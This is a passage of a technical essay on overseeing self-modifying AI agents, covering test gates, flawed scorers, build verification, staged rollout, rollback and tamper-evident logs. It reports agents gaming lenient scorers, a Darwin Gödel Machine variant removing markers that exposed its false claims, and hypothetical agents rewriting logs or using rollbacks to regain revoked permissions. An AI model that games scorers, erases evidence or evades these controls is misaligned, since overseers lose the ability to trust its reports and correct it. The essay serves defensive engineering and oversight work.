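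More test tasks do not necessarily solve this, because a larger sample makes the small gain from dropping a safeguard easier to detect and can lead a gate to accept the deletion. So and colleagues found that the harnesses kept their backup protection if the agent could not edit the safety rules, or if the gate also tested each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time. An engineer replacing a retired model should repeat the safety tests with the new one, because an old pass may have depended on the old model.

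### How many old cases to replay

Suppose a change breaks a share $q$ of the jobs that used to work, and the gate replays $n$ of those jobs chosen at random. If every broken job fails visibly, the chance that the gate catches the change is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.05$ and two protected cases, this is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. The gate misses the change about nine times in ten. To find the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of detection, solve

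$$0.95^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

which means 59 cases.

| Cases replayed | Detection if 5% of jobs break | Detection if 1% of jobs break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 59 | 95.2% | 44.7% |
| 299 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The misses add up when an agent changes itself often. If ten successive changes each break a random 5% of the jobs that still work, there is about a 36% chance that two protected cases will miss all ten. By then, about 40% of the original jobs no longer work.

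A broken job may sometimes succeed. If it fails in only half of its replays, the gate needs 119 cases for the same 95% chance. More cases also mean more false alarms. If a sound job has a 2% chance of failing by accident, a gate that replays 59 jobs and rejects a change after any failure will block 70% of harmless changes. It can avoid most of these rejections by replaying each failed job and rejecting the change only if the job fails again. A sound job has a 0.04% chance of failing twice in a row, so the gate would then block about 2% of harmless changes, but it would also miss more intermittent faults.

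Choosing relevant cases takes less work than replaying many random ones. Version 42 changes how the history treats failed commands, so a single job with a failed command is a more useful test than dozens without one. The reviewers' findings and the diff can both point to such cases. The gate in Tayebati and colleagues' system did not rank protected cases by relevance, but they list doing so as an important variant to test.

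*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) looks for boundary cases, where a new rule might apply when it shouldn't. One agent wrote a useful rule for rescheduling calendar events but applied it to any request containing the word "reschedule". The rule did well on its target, but the boundary and archived cases exposed the problem, and the gate sent it back for refinement. Random cases are still necessary because a team can only choose relevant cases for the kinds of damage it thinks of.

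### Who tests the tests

All of these methods rely on a scorer that measures the right thing. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with unusually detailed checks on its scorers and reports several ways they failed. The agent searches for better solutions to problems in fields such as quantum computing and chip design. A separate loop can edit the prompts, tools and "playbook" of lessons in the agent's harness, but the scorers and the gate belong to a protected kernel.

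The gate runs each proposed version on three tasks that the agent may learn from and two held-out tasks. It accepts the version only if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise, and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the gain exceeds 0.3, a person must review the change before it takes effect, because a gain that large may well come from a fault in the scorer. This happened when a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers used to detect its false claims.

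If the five tasks were a random sample of the agent's work, they would catch a change that breaks 5% of that work only 23% of the time. The limits also apply to each change separately, so three accepted changes that each raise the cost by half would together make the agent about 3.4 times as expensive.

The gate has tested only one change to the playbook. The agent had drawn four lessons from 16 earlier runs, including advice not to repeat searches that had already failed. With these lessons, its score on the first group of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, and its held-out score stayed at 1.000. But the cost rose from \$2.72 to \$5.50, 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected the change, and the original harness produced every research result in the paper. Ganesan notes that the gain was within the noise, because each task ran only once. One rejection on cost is weak evidence of whether the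 gate would stop a harmful edit.

The scorers for the research problems had a harder time. Agents exploited lenient ones four times, usually within one round of work.

| Problem | What the agents submitted | Fault in the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model that can add 10-digit numbers | A model with "one" adjustable number, after moving four others into the code as constants | It did not count the constants |
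| Quantum error-correcting code | An unproven larger code, which scored 0.813 against 0.80 for a proven smaller one | It gave too much credit for partial solutions |
| Planets in telescope data, first scorer | Glitches recorded as dips in starlight of 500–1,200%, although a planet cannot block more than 100% | It had no physical limits |
| Planets in telescope data, second scorer | 240 single dips and 39 pairs | It did not limit the credit for such events |

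The gain on the quantum code was only 0.013, so a rule that sends large gains to a person for review would not have flagged it. In two cases the agents disclosed the exploit, one in a notebook and the other when asked about risks. Ganesan recommends reading agents' notes as a low-effort way to find such problems, though this would not work with an agent that hides the problems.

Ganesan attributes the trustworthiness of the results to hidden test data and to tests of the scorers on known cases. For the planet search, the hidden data came from later observations that the agents could not read. Hidden data protects against answers tailored to the visible data but does little against a faulty scoring formula. The catalogue that exploited the first scorer still scored 77.5 points on the hidden data, but only 21.75 after Ganesan repaired the scorer.

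The system can also run without a person to choose the problem or approve the scorer. An agent writes the scorer along with calibration cases, which are valid and invalid solutions whose correct outcomes are known. The kernel checks that the scorer produces those outcomes. Then a second agent tries to build invalid solutions that the scorer will accept, and the kernel runs each attempt. After the search, a third agent that has never seen the scorer writes its own program to check the final answer.

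In three such runs, the scorers rejected every invalid solution, with 18 to 24 attempts in each audit. The first audit also found that the scorer's author had used an outdated record, which would have made a known result look like a discovery. But in the second run, the score pointed the wrong way and nobody noticed. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. For a solution with $x$ comparisons, the agent intended the score on the left but installed the one on the right:

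$$s_{\text{intended}} = \frac{186 - x}{11}, \qquad s_{\text{installed}} = \frac{x - 175}{11}.$$

The worst reference solution, with 186 comparisons, therefore scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as a regression and left it out of the report. The auditing agent calculated the record's score as 0.545, the value the intended formula gives. The agent that wrote the report noticed that the two numbers differed but did not find out why.

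No agent found a solution with 179 comparisons, so the error did not affect the result. The checks missed the error because they tested which solutions the scorer accepted, but not whether it ranked them correctly. The calibration cases already included solutions with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons, so comparing their scores would have exposed the error. Ganesan, who had made the same error by hand on the chip task, plans to add this check.

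The company in the invented example could keep version 42 to check its gate. Whenever someone changes the scorer or the protected jobs, the gate should still reject version 42 and accept a corrected version that records every failed call.

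## Activating a reviewed change and restoring the old version if it fails

If none of the gate's test jobs includes a failed command, version 42 would pass and the company would put it into service. Because reviewers read source files and the computer runs a program built from them, someone has to confirm that the two match before activating the program. They also have to be able to return to version 41 afterwards.

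### A build can add what the source does not contain

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program. The Unix C compiler was written in C, so an older compiler had to build each new one.

Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the login program and added a second, secret password to the compiled program. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have found this change. He then made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. After building this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source, because the altered compiler put them back every time it compiled the clean version. The source of both programs then looked harmless, but the secret password still worked. Thompson concluded that no amount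 of reading source code protects against an untrusted builder.

A self-modifying agent has the same structure if version 41 builds version 42, which builds version 43. The same problem could also arise by accident. Suppose version 41's build script copies a stored prompt file containing an outdated instruction. A reviewer deletes the instruction from the source, but each build puts it back because each new version inherits the script. Harnesses written in a language such as Python need little compiling, but a build still installs libraries, combines files and generates settings, and any of these steps can introduce something no reviewer saw.

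Reproducible builds make such additions easier to detect. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce identical files. Developers first have to remove accidental differences, such as timestamps or the order in which the computer lists files. Two parties can then build the source separately and compare hashes of the results. If the agent is the only builder, there is nothing to compare its output with, so at least one build should come from a machine the agent cannot reach.

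A signed build record lists the source, tools and instructions a builder used and gives the hash of the result. It lets the company reject a program that came from somewhere else, but the signature doesn't prove that nobody had tampered with the builder. In 2020, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers inside the software maker SolarWinds replaced a source file during the build and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting update and sent it to customers.

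Comparing two builds also fails if both builders use the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he set out fully in his 2009 dissertation, addresses this case with a second compiler. Let $c_A$ be the suspect compiler, $s_A$ its source and $c_T$ the second compiler, and write $c(s)$ for the program that compiler $c$ makes from source $s$. The test has two stages:

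$$X = c_T(s_A), \qquad Y = X(s_A).$$

The files $X$ and $c_A$ will probably differ, because different compilers generate different instructions. But if $c_A$ contains no hidden change, both come from the same source and should behave the same way, so compiling $s_A$ with $X$ should produce a file $Y$ that is identical to $c_A$. If $Y$ and $c_A$ differ, something other than the source has influenced one of them. The test requires a compiler that produces the same output each time, and a second compiler that does not contain the same hidden change. Wheeler applied the test to the widely used GCC compiler, and also used it to detect a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

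A match shows that the program corresponds to its source, but the source may still be faulty. The code that drops failed calls is visible in version 42's source, so every honest builder would reproduce the fault. The method also can't check the language model that wrote the change, since two models given the same task will normally write different code.

### Moving work to the new version

The company can activate version 42 in stages:

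1. Build the approved source on two machines outside the agent's control and compare the hashes. Stop if they differ.
2. Archive version 41 and leave it running.
3. Start version 42 beside it in shadow mode, where it receives copies of real requests but cannot act on outside systems.
4. Run health checks. Version 42 should start, complete a known job, write to the protected history and obey the stop command. It should also still be able to edit code and request a build.
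5. Give version 42 a small share of live jobs, with limits fixed in advance.
6. Increase the share in steps if version 42 stays within the limits. Version 41 finishes the jobs it has already begun.
7. Keep version 41 installed and ready to start until version 42 has handled enough work.

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) uses the engineering term "canary" for the limited live trial. The trial can limit the customers, tools, data, running time and money involved, as well as the share of jobs given to the new version. Lonkar considers splitting requests between versions sufficient for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that changes records may need to stay in shadow mode or ask for approval before each action.

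The candidate must not change itself during the trial, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the tests. Lonkar would treat any such change as a new candidate. The operators should record the hashes of both versions, the amount of work each handled, any alerts and the reason for any rollback.

A small trial limits the harm but may miss the fault. Suppose the company handles 200 jobs a day and version 42 mishandles 2.5% of them. If it receives 5% of the jobs for three days, it handles 30, and the chance that none of them goes wrong is

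$$0.975^{30} \approx 0.47.$$

If it received half of the jobs, it would handle 300 in the same time. The trial would then almost certainly include a mishandled job, but seven or eight customers would probably be affected. Someone has to inspect a sample of the finished work to notice the failures, as in the replay tests.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If each daily check uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a two-week trial of a sound version has about a 51% chance of at least one. Lonkar therefore calls for statistical methods designed for repeated checks, or for fixed limits such as a maximum number of tool errors. The procedure has not been tried on a real agent. Lonkar's only experiments simulate the statistical tests that come before the canary.

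### Who may stop or reverse the change

Lonkar requires someone to have explicit authority to stop the trial, and would use the risk of the change to set the approval level and rollback authority before the tests begin. It makes sense to let more people stop the trial than continue it. Any engineer on duty, or the protected monitoring code, could return the company to version 41, but only the person responsible for the gate could increase version 42's share. Version 42 could report a problem but could not extend its own trial or delay a stop.

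In Ouroboros, a supervisor outside the agent reads the operator's stop command before any of the agent's code handles it, then ends all of the agent's processes. The system also runs health checks on new versions and rolls back automatically after a crash. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episodes of the agent resisting a shutdown.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that a rescue function activated when nearly all the files in an uncommitted working copy disappeared, before an operator reset the system. The function helped in that case, but a similar one could restore files an operator had deliberately removed. They therefore let the agent's preservation functions evolve, but the supervisor keeps the power to halt, replace or roll back the agent.

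### How Enoch recovers from a failed update

*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes Enoch, a personal agent that combines human approval with automatic recovery. Enoch's "body" is a Git repository containing its code, prompts, tools, tests and update procedure. Enoch keeps memories and credentials separately as private state, and uses a language model run as an outside service.

A change may start from a user's request, the agent's past work or an idea from the model. Enoch edits a separate working copy, runs the tests and publishes the result as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the official version. A person decides whether to merge it. If the tests fail or the person says no, the official version does not change.

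After a merge, Enoch updates itself and runs health checks. If they fail, it restores the previous revision and does not restart into the failed one. Many computers automatically restart a program that stops, so if the startup settings still pointed to the failed revision, Enoch could crash and restart indefinitely.

Enoch passed all 753 tests in its suite, which covered updates as well as ordinary work. Most of the tests used simulated services, and Zhao and Zhao say the results show that the mechanisms run, not that the agent is reliable over long periods. They also acknowledge that the part of Enoch that writes changes has wider file access than a production system should allow.

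Enoch can propose edits to the update procedure and diagnostic checks. If a person merges a change that breaks the recovery code, nothing would be able to reverse the next failed update. A small recovery program outside the repository would avoid this problem. The health checks also need to test more than whether the agent starts, since version 42 starts and answers normally.

### Code, data and working environment

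When Enoch restores its previous revision, its memories stay unchanged because they are not part of the body. Exo, the harness with the protected history and guardian, lets operators restore three parts of the system independently. Krentsel and colleagues describe what each operation covers.

| Part restored | What returns | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An earlier executor, once the guardian has accepted it again | History, memory and sandbox |
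| Stored data | An earlier copy of a memory or file, or a new branch that continues from an earlier event | The original record of later events |
| Working environment | The files and installed software in a sandbox snapshot | The history, and anything the snapshot omitted |

The contents of a snapshot depend on the service that provides the sandbox. With Docker, a common system for running isolated programs, an image snapshot omits the memory of running processes, so a half-finished calculation will not resume. The snapshot also omits source files that are stored on the host machine and only appear inside the sandbox. Exo makes the executor's source available in the sandbox for editing, so restoring a Docker image may leave the agent's latest edits in place.

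In each case, Exo keeps the original history and records the rollback, so the restored agent can find out what it tried before and why that failed. If the rollback removed that evidence, the agent might propose the same faulty change again.

Restoring one part can leave it incompatible with another. If version 42 stored memories in a new format, version 41 might be unable to read them. Lonkar recommends a recovery package that lists memory formats and tool versions and gives the steps for converting data back. The team should then rehearse the recovery, because untested instructions may fail.

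Even a small change may have to be undone in a specific order. In one example from *EvoUndo* (2026), a program saves an agent's retry limit before changing it to 5, so it can restore the old value later. Another change adds two connected parts, a function that runs after certain events and code that every request passes through. To undo this change, the program must remove the parts in the reverse of the order in which it added them. The paper's basic undo language could not coordinate the two parts, so the recovery failed.

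### What restoring version 41 leaves undone

Suppose version 42 has been in service for five days when an engineer discovers that it hasn't been recording failed calls. Restoring version 41's code takes a few minutes, and the agent starts recording failed calls again. This doesn't recover the records of failures from the past five days, because version 42 never stored them and version 41's archive ends before they happened.

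The engineer could also restore version 41's archived memory. This would remove the misleading entries but lose five days of genuine results. It is better to keep the newer history and mark the period as incomplete, so that the model does not take the absence of failures as evidence that everything worked. The engineer may be able to reconstruct some of the missing calls from logs on other systems.

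Anything the agent derived from the faulty history also needs checking, such as a skill it wrote because a method appeared never to fail. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) counts only the affected items that someone has discovered when it measures how complete a rollback is. These can include skills, permissions, stored plans and outputs. If the engineer finds and repairs four of ten affected items, the rollback counts as complete although six remain. A completeness figure therefore needs a description of how the team searched for affected items.

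Restoring the old version does not undo messages, payments or changes to other companies' systems. The company can send a correction or request a refund, but these are new actions that may fail. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a trial begins and applying stricter controls to them.

A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken in an external system. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent connected to simulated services. The agent repeated a successful transaction in all 10 trials where they restored it to a point just before that transaction, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. Banks can recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generated a new number each time, so the second request looked like a new transaction.

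Restoring only the code reduces this risk, because version 41 can read the completed payments in the newer history. But version 42's fault can leave payments out of that history. If the bank made a payment but its reply never arrived, version 42 had no usable result and recorded nothing. Version 41 would find no record of the payment and might send it again.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with this log. The system would return the old result without acting again if the request matched an earlier one, and otherwise block the request until someone explicitly approved a separate course of action. They have not built this system and acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request. For payments, protected code could instead assign each job one reference number and keep it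 through every rollback, so the bank would recognise a repeat even if the agent had no record of the first attempt.

### Permissions that return with an old version

An archived version may contain permissions that it should no longer have. Suppose version 41's settings allow it to read payroll data, and the owner withdraws that permission while version 42 is running. If an engineer restores version 41 with its old settings, that version can read payroll data again.

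Single-use approvals can return in the same way. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, the agent used an approval and then went back to an earlier state in which it still had that approval. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

In Zhu and Wang's authorization protocol, the ledger that counts a restored version as new for spending does the same for permissions, so the restored version needs new evidence and a new approval. The ledger gives each version $g$ an identifier

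$$\text{id}(g) = H\big(R, n_g, \text{par}(g), A_g, m_g\big).$$

$H$ is a hash function, $R$ identifies the original grant of authority, $\text{par}(g)$ is the version being replaced, $A_g$ is a set of lineage marks, and $m_g$ is the hash of the version's manifest. The ledger issues a new serial number $n_g$ each time it registers a version. If an engineer restores version 41's files after version 42, the ledger registers them as version 43. Version 43 has the same manifest hash as version 41 but a new serial number, so version 41's approvals do not apply to it.

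The restored version also receives no more authority than the version it replaces still has. If $\alpha_{42}$ is version 42's remaining authority, the rule requires

$$\alpha_{43} \sqsubseteq \alpha_{42},$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "no greater than" for every permission and budget. If version 42 had lost access to payroll data, version 43 could not regain it through the rollback, whatever its old settings contained.

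Revocation uses the lineage marks. Each version carries all its parent's marks and one of its own, and it may act only if none of its marks is on the ledger's list of revoked marks:

$$A_g = A_{\text{par}(g)} \cup \{a_g\}, \qquad A_g \cap \text{Revoked} = \varnothing.$$

This rule also applies to copies that were offline at the time, since the ledger checks them the next time they try to act. It can complicate recovery, however. Version 43 runs version 41's code but descends from version 42, so it loses its authority if the owner revokes version 42's mark. The owner would then need a fresh grant from an authority outside the agent, which the protocol issues only when no version is active. If the owner retires version 42 instead, the ledger leaves version 43's authority in place.

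### Running two versions during a trial

To replace a version, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single transaction, so the two never hold authority at the same time. This prevents an old copy from acting after its replacement takes over, but it makes a gradual trial harder. To run the old and new code side by side, the company would have to divide version 41's authority between two successors, one with the old files and one with the new.

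In Zhu and Wang's prototype, two active versions also cannot hold the same permission. For both successors to email customers, the company would need to define a separate permission for each customer group. The protocol has no operation for merging allocations, so when the trial ended, the remaining version could not take over the other's unused budget. Shadow mode avoids these difficulties because the new version takes no outside actions.

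### What the authorization proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that a rollback cannot restore old authority if ten assumptions hold. Every protected action must pass through the ledger's checks, including the check for revoked ancestors. The ledger must record every version's parent and enough detail about each action to apply the rules. Identities and approvals must be genuine, at least one certifier must be outside the candidate's control, and a transfer must never exceed the remaining authority. The ledger must make each change completely or not at all, and a repeated request must not count as a new one.

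The remaining assumption is that the ledger never goes back to an earlier state. Restoring a whole machine from backup would violate this assumption if the ledger is on that machine, because revocations recorded after the backup would disappear. The ledger therefore needs separate storage and its own recovery procedure.

The evaluation used 32 prepared cases, of which the protocol should allow 14 and deny 18. The prototype gave the expected answer in every case through each of two interfaces. In one test, an old version had used 90 of 100 tokens, and its successor could use only the remaining 10. The researchers also interrupted a replacement at 16 points while the computer was writing it to disk. After each interruption, the system recovered to the state before or after the replacement, with exactly one active version.

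Zhu and Wang compared their protocol with simplified versions of other rules. One rule, which checked each new version separately against a fixed limit, gave the expected answer in 29 of the 32 cases. It failed when sibling versions copied a permission or when an old lineage should have lost its authority. The cases were chosen to test such failures, so the scores don't show how often these failures occur in practice.

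The researchers also connected the prototype to a descendant of Enoch and to a copy of the Darwin Gödel Machine with one scripted edit. In both, the new version could act after a restart and the old one could not. The researchers did not test a deployed agent or a long series of self-edits, and the prototype does not verify who sends it commands. The results show that the software follows its rules in the tested cases, but not that a company could route every action of a working agent through it.

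### Whether recovery should skip review

Ouroboros exempts a rollback from review if it restores a state that the reviewers have already approved. The restored code has not changed since its approval, which a hash can confirm. Skipping review saves time when a broken agent may be doing harm. Review could also block the repair, either because the review system itself is broken or because the reviewers often raise objections.

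However, someone may since have found a security fault in the old version, or its memory format and model may no longer be compatible with the rest of the system. The exemption could also let an agent remove a restriction by returning to an earlier version without it, unless someone outside the agent has to authorise the rollback.

Exo sends restored code through its guardian again, but by default the guardian checks only that the code still builds. Zhu and Wang require new evidence and a new approval every time. This can be fast because their protocol does not require anyone to reread the code. An independent service could check that the files match an approved version, that no one has marked that version unfit, and that its permissions are current, then issue the approval within seconds.

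A rollback can reasonably skip a new code review if these checks pass and the operator or protected monitoring code starts it. This exemption should normally cover only the version that the failed one replaced, since older versions are more likely to lack a security fix. If the agent asks to restore an old version because it expects better results, the request should go through the full review like any other proposal.

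## Building a record in which later deletion or editing shows

An engineer who restores version 41 without a new review relies on the record to show that the reviewers approved it and that nobody has since marked it unfit. An agent that could edit the record could make a rejected version look approved, or delete the reasons for a rejection before proposing the same change again.

### What to record about each change

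Nobody can update an old entry in an append-only log, so each stage of a change needs its own entry. These entries should all include the hash of the change so that a reader can find them together.

| Stage | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Author, parent version, hash of the diff, purpose of the change |
| Review | Each reviewer's name or exact model, the verdicts and findings, and the hash of the diff they read |
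| Tests | The jobs replayed, the scores of the old and new versions, and the hash of the scorer |
| Activation | Who approved it, the hash of the built program, and the share of live jobs it receives |
| Rollback | Who ordered it and why, the version withdrawn and the version restored |

Every entry also needs a serial number and a timestamp. The protected layer should supply both, because an agent that sets its own timestamps could backdate an entry. Long material, such as the full diff and the test output, can stay in the version archive with only its hash in the log.

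### Refusing deletion and revealing it

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a log entry; only the storage can. It lists writable CDs, write-once disks and paper, and mentions that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. Some cloud services now offer a software equivalent that prevents a file from being deleted or overwritten before a set date, though an administrator may be able to override this, depending on the provider and settings.

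Someone could replace a write-once disk with a new one that holds a different log, and a reader who had never seen the original could not tell. Cryptography can reveal the substitution. A company that wants to investigate a bad self-edit needs both write-once storage and cryptography, because with cryptography alone its engineers may learn that entries are missing but be unable to find out what was in them.

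### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash of the entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value such as 0000.

Suppose that the company blocks a change only if two reviewers object, and that one reviewer objected to version 42. The log then contains these four entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

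| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 41 proposes version 42 | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | Two reviewers approve; one objects that failed calls disappear | a31f | 77c0 |
| 3 | All five replayed jobs pass | 77c0 | e4d2 |
| 4 | Version 42 enters service | e4d2 | 09b8 |

After the fault becomes known, someone changes entry 2 to "Three reviewers approve". The hash of entry 2 is now c5e6, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 77c0. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch at entry 3. Correcting the value in entry 3 changes that entry's hash, so the mismatch moves to entry 4.

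Entry 4 has no successor, and this is the weakness of the method. An attacker who can write to the whole log can continue to the end:

1. Change entry 2, which gives it the hash c5e6.
2. Put c5e6 into entry 3, whose hash becomes b81d.
3. Put b81d into entry 4, whose hash becomes 1f7a.

Every link matches again. The attacker needs no secret, because hash functions are public, and an ordinary computer can recompute the hashes of a million short entries in seconds. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. If the attacker removes entry 4, the remaining three still form a valid chain.

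The company can detect both attacks with an external digest, which is a hash of the log's state at a given moment, held by a party outside the system. When version 42 entered service, protected code should have sent the last hash, 09b8, and the number of entries, 4, to someone the agent can't influence. An engineer who recomputes the altered log gets 1f7a instead and knows the log has changed. If entry 4 is missing, the number of entries doesn't match the number that was sent.

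Where the digest should be kept depends on who might alter the log. Keeping it in a separate account that the agent cannot reach is enough to detect edits by the agent. If a customer suspects the company of rewriting the log, the customer, an auditor or the public has to hold the digest. In the 1990s, the timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*, so that too many people had copies for anyone to change them all.

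### Merkle trees

To check one early entry in a hash chain against the latest digest, a reader needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter by arranging the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. Its best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The logs don't prevent an issuer from creating a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it there and have it withdrawn.

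Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree used in these logs. Their specification, RFC 9162, has experimental status and is not an internet standard, although they note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. Each entry first gets a hash of its own, called a leaf:

$$L_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i).$$

The log then hashes neighbouring results together until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, this takes three rounds:

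$$N_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, L_1 \,\|\, L_2), \qquad N_{1\text{–}4} = H(1 \,\|\, N_{12} \,\|\, N_{34}), \qquad R_8 = H(1 \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, N_{5\text{–}8}).$$

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes entries from combined hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The root $R_8$ depends on all eight entries and serves as the digest.

Suppose a customer wants proof that the reviewer's objection, entry 2, is in the log. The company sends entry 2 and three hashes: $L_1$, $N_{34}$ and $N_{5\text{–}8}$. The customer computes $L_2$ from the entry, combines it with $L_1$ to get $N_{12}$, combines that with $N_{34}$ to get $N_{1\text{–}4}$, and combines that with $N_{5\text{–}8}$ to get the root. If the result equals the root that an outside party holds, entry 2 is in the log exactly as the customer received it. This is an inclusion proof, and the customer doesn't need to see the other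 seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with $2^{20}$ entries (about a million), the proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. If the log grew from four entries to eight, one hash is enough. The reader already has the old root, $N_{1\text{–}4}$, and combines it with $N_{5\text{–}8}$ to get the new one. If the log grew from six entries to eight, the reader needs $N_{1\text{–}4}$, $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$, and uses them to compute both roots:

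$$R_6 = H(1 \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, N_{56}), \qquad R_8 = H\big(1 \,\|\, N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, N_{56} \,\|\, N_{78})\big).$$

If someone had altered entry 2 in the meantime, $N_{1\text{–}4}$ would differ between the old and new trees, and no single set of hashes could produce both roots. For a log of $n$ entries, the proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 21 for about a million entries.

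Certificate logs return a signed receipt when they accept an entry. If the log can't later produce an inclusion proof for that entry, whoever holds the receipt has evidence against the log's operator. Reviewers of a self-modifying system could ask for a receipt for each verdict.

A log that contains only self-modifications may not need a tree. At Ouroboros's rate of nearly seven self-modifications a day, with five entries for each, the log would grow by fewer than 13,000 entries a year. Anyone could recompute a chain of that length in under a second. A tree is more useful if the log also includes every tool call, or if outsiders should be able to check one entry without reading customers' data in the others.

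### Witnesses

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the version of the log whose root the reader checks it against. The log's operator could keep two versions, one with the reviewer's objection for the engineers and one without it for the auditor. Each would have its own root, and every proof within it would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can do this, but their specification leaves the remedy to others and treats each log as a trusted third party.

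The engineers and the auditor could discover the deception by comparing their roots for the same number of entries, but witnesses do this for them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last digest it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The check uses only hashes, so the witness learns nothing about the entries. Readers accept a digest only if enough witnesses have signed it.

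If there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $q$ signatures, an operator who wants two conflicting logs accepted needs at least

$$2q - n$$

witnesses to sign both. With three witnesses and two required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator needs three. The stricter rule is also more fragile, because the company can't get a new digest accepted while two of the five witnesses are out of service. Witnesses under the same owner's control should count as one.

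Schneier and Kelsey described an early form of this arrangement, in which machines that keep logs regularly exchange the latest values of their hash chains. Each machine enters the values it receives in its own log, so an intruder who rewrites one log also has to rewrite the others to hide the change. A company with several agents could link their logs this way, though it would gain little if all the logs were on one machine.

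### Keys that no longer exist

Digests and witnesses require regular contact with outside parties, but forward-secure logging protects old entries even when the machine is offline for long periods. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the underlying property in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a practical scheme the following year.

The machine that keeps the log begins with a secret key $A_0$, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses a new key for each entry. Leaving out the encryption, which hides old entries from an intruder, the scheme computes

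$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, e_j), \qquad Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

$Y_j$ is the hash chain. $Z_j$ is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key $A_j$. As soon as the machine has written the entry, it computes the next key and destroys the old one.

Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 100. The machine's memory contains $A_{101}$, but the intruder can't run the hash function backwards to find $A_{100}$ or any earlier key. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write valid replacements. The intruder also can't cut the log off after entry 60 and continue from there, because entry 61 would need $A_{61}$, which the intruder can't recover. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can compute every key and check the whole log the next time the two machines are in contact.

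Because the trusted machine has all the keys, it could also forge the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this with public-key cryptography, which lets people verify entries without being able to create them.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after the intruder takes control. Their scheme therefore suits a machine that is trustworthy for most of its life and is compromised at a single moment. A self-modifying agent may have no such moment. If the agent can edit the logging code, one version could be written to keep a copy of every old key, and any entry made under that version could then be forged. So the code that replaces the keys has to be in the protected layer.

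An old key could also survive in the version archive. A snapshot of the whole machine includes whatever key was in memory, and anyone who can read the snapshot can compute all the later keys. Restoring the snapshot would also bring a used key back into service. Engineers should keep the logging key out of the archive. After each restoration, they should start a new log with a new key and include the old log's last hash in the first entry.

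### How much can change between two digests

If the company sends a digest every ten minutes, an attacker can still replace up to ten minutes of entries. Suppose protected code sends a digest at 14:00, a test of version 42 fails at 14:01, and a faulty edit gives the agent write access to the log at 14:09. The agent could replace everything written since 14:00, including the failed test. The digest sent at 14:10 would then match the altered log. If an agent makes one tool call a second, 600 entries could be exposed this way.

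Shorter intervals reduce the exposure. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer should set the interval according to how often break-ins are likely, and point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection could send each entry away as it writes it. For self-changes, the gate could hold back a new version until an outside party has confirmed a digest that covers the proposal, the reviews and the tests. A delay of a second or two matters little for changes that happen a few times a day.

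Forward-secure keys help with the entries that remain exposed. At 14:09 the key for the 14:01 entry is already gone, so the agent could delete the record of the failed test but couldn't replace it with a pass.

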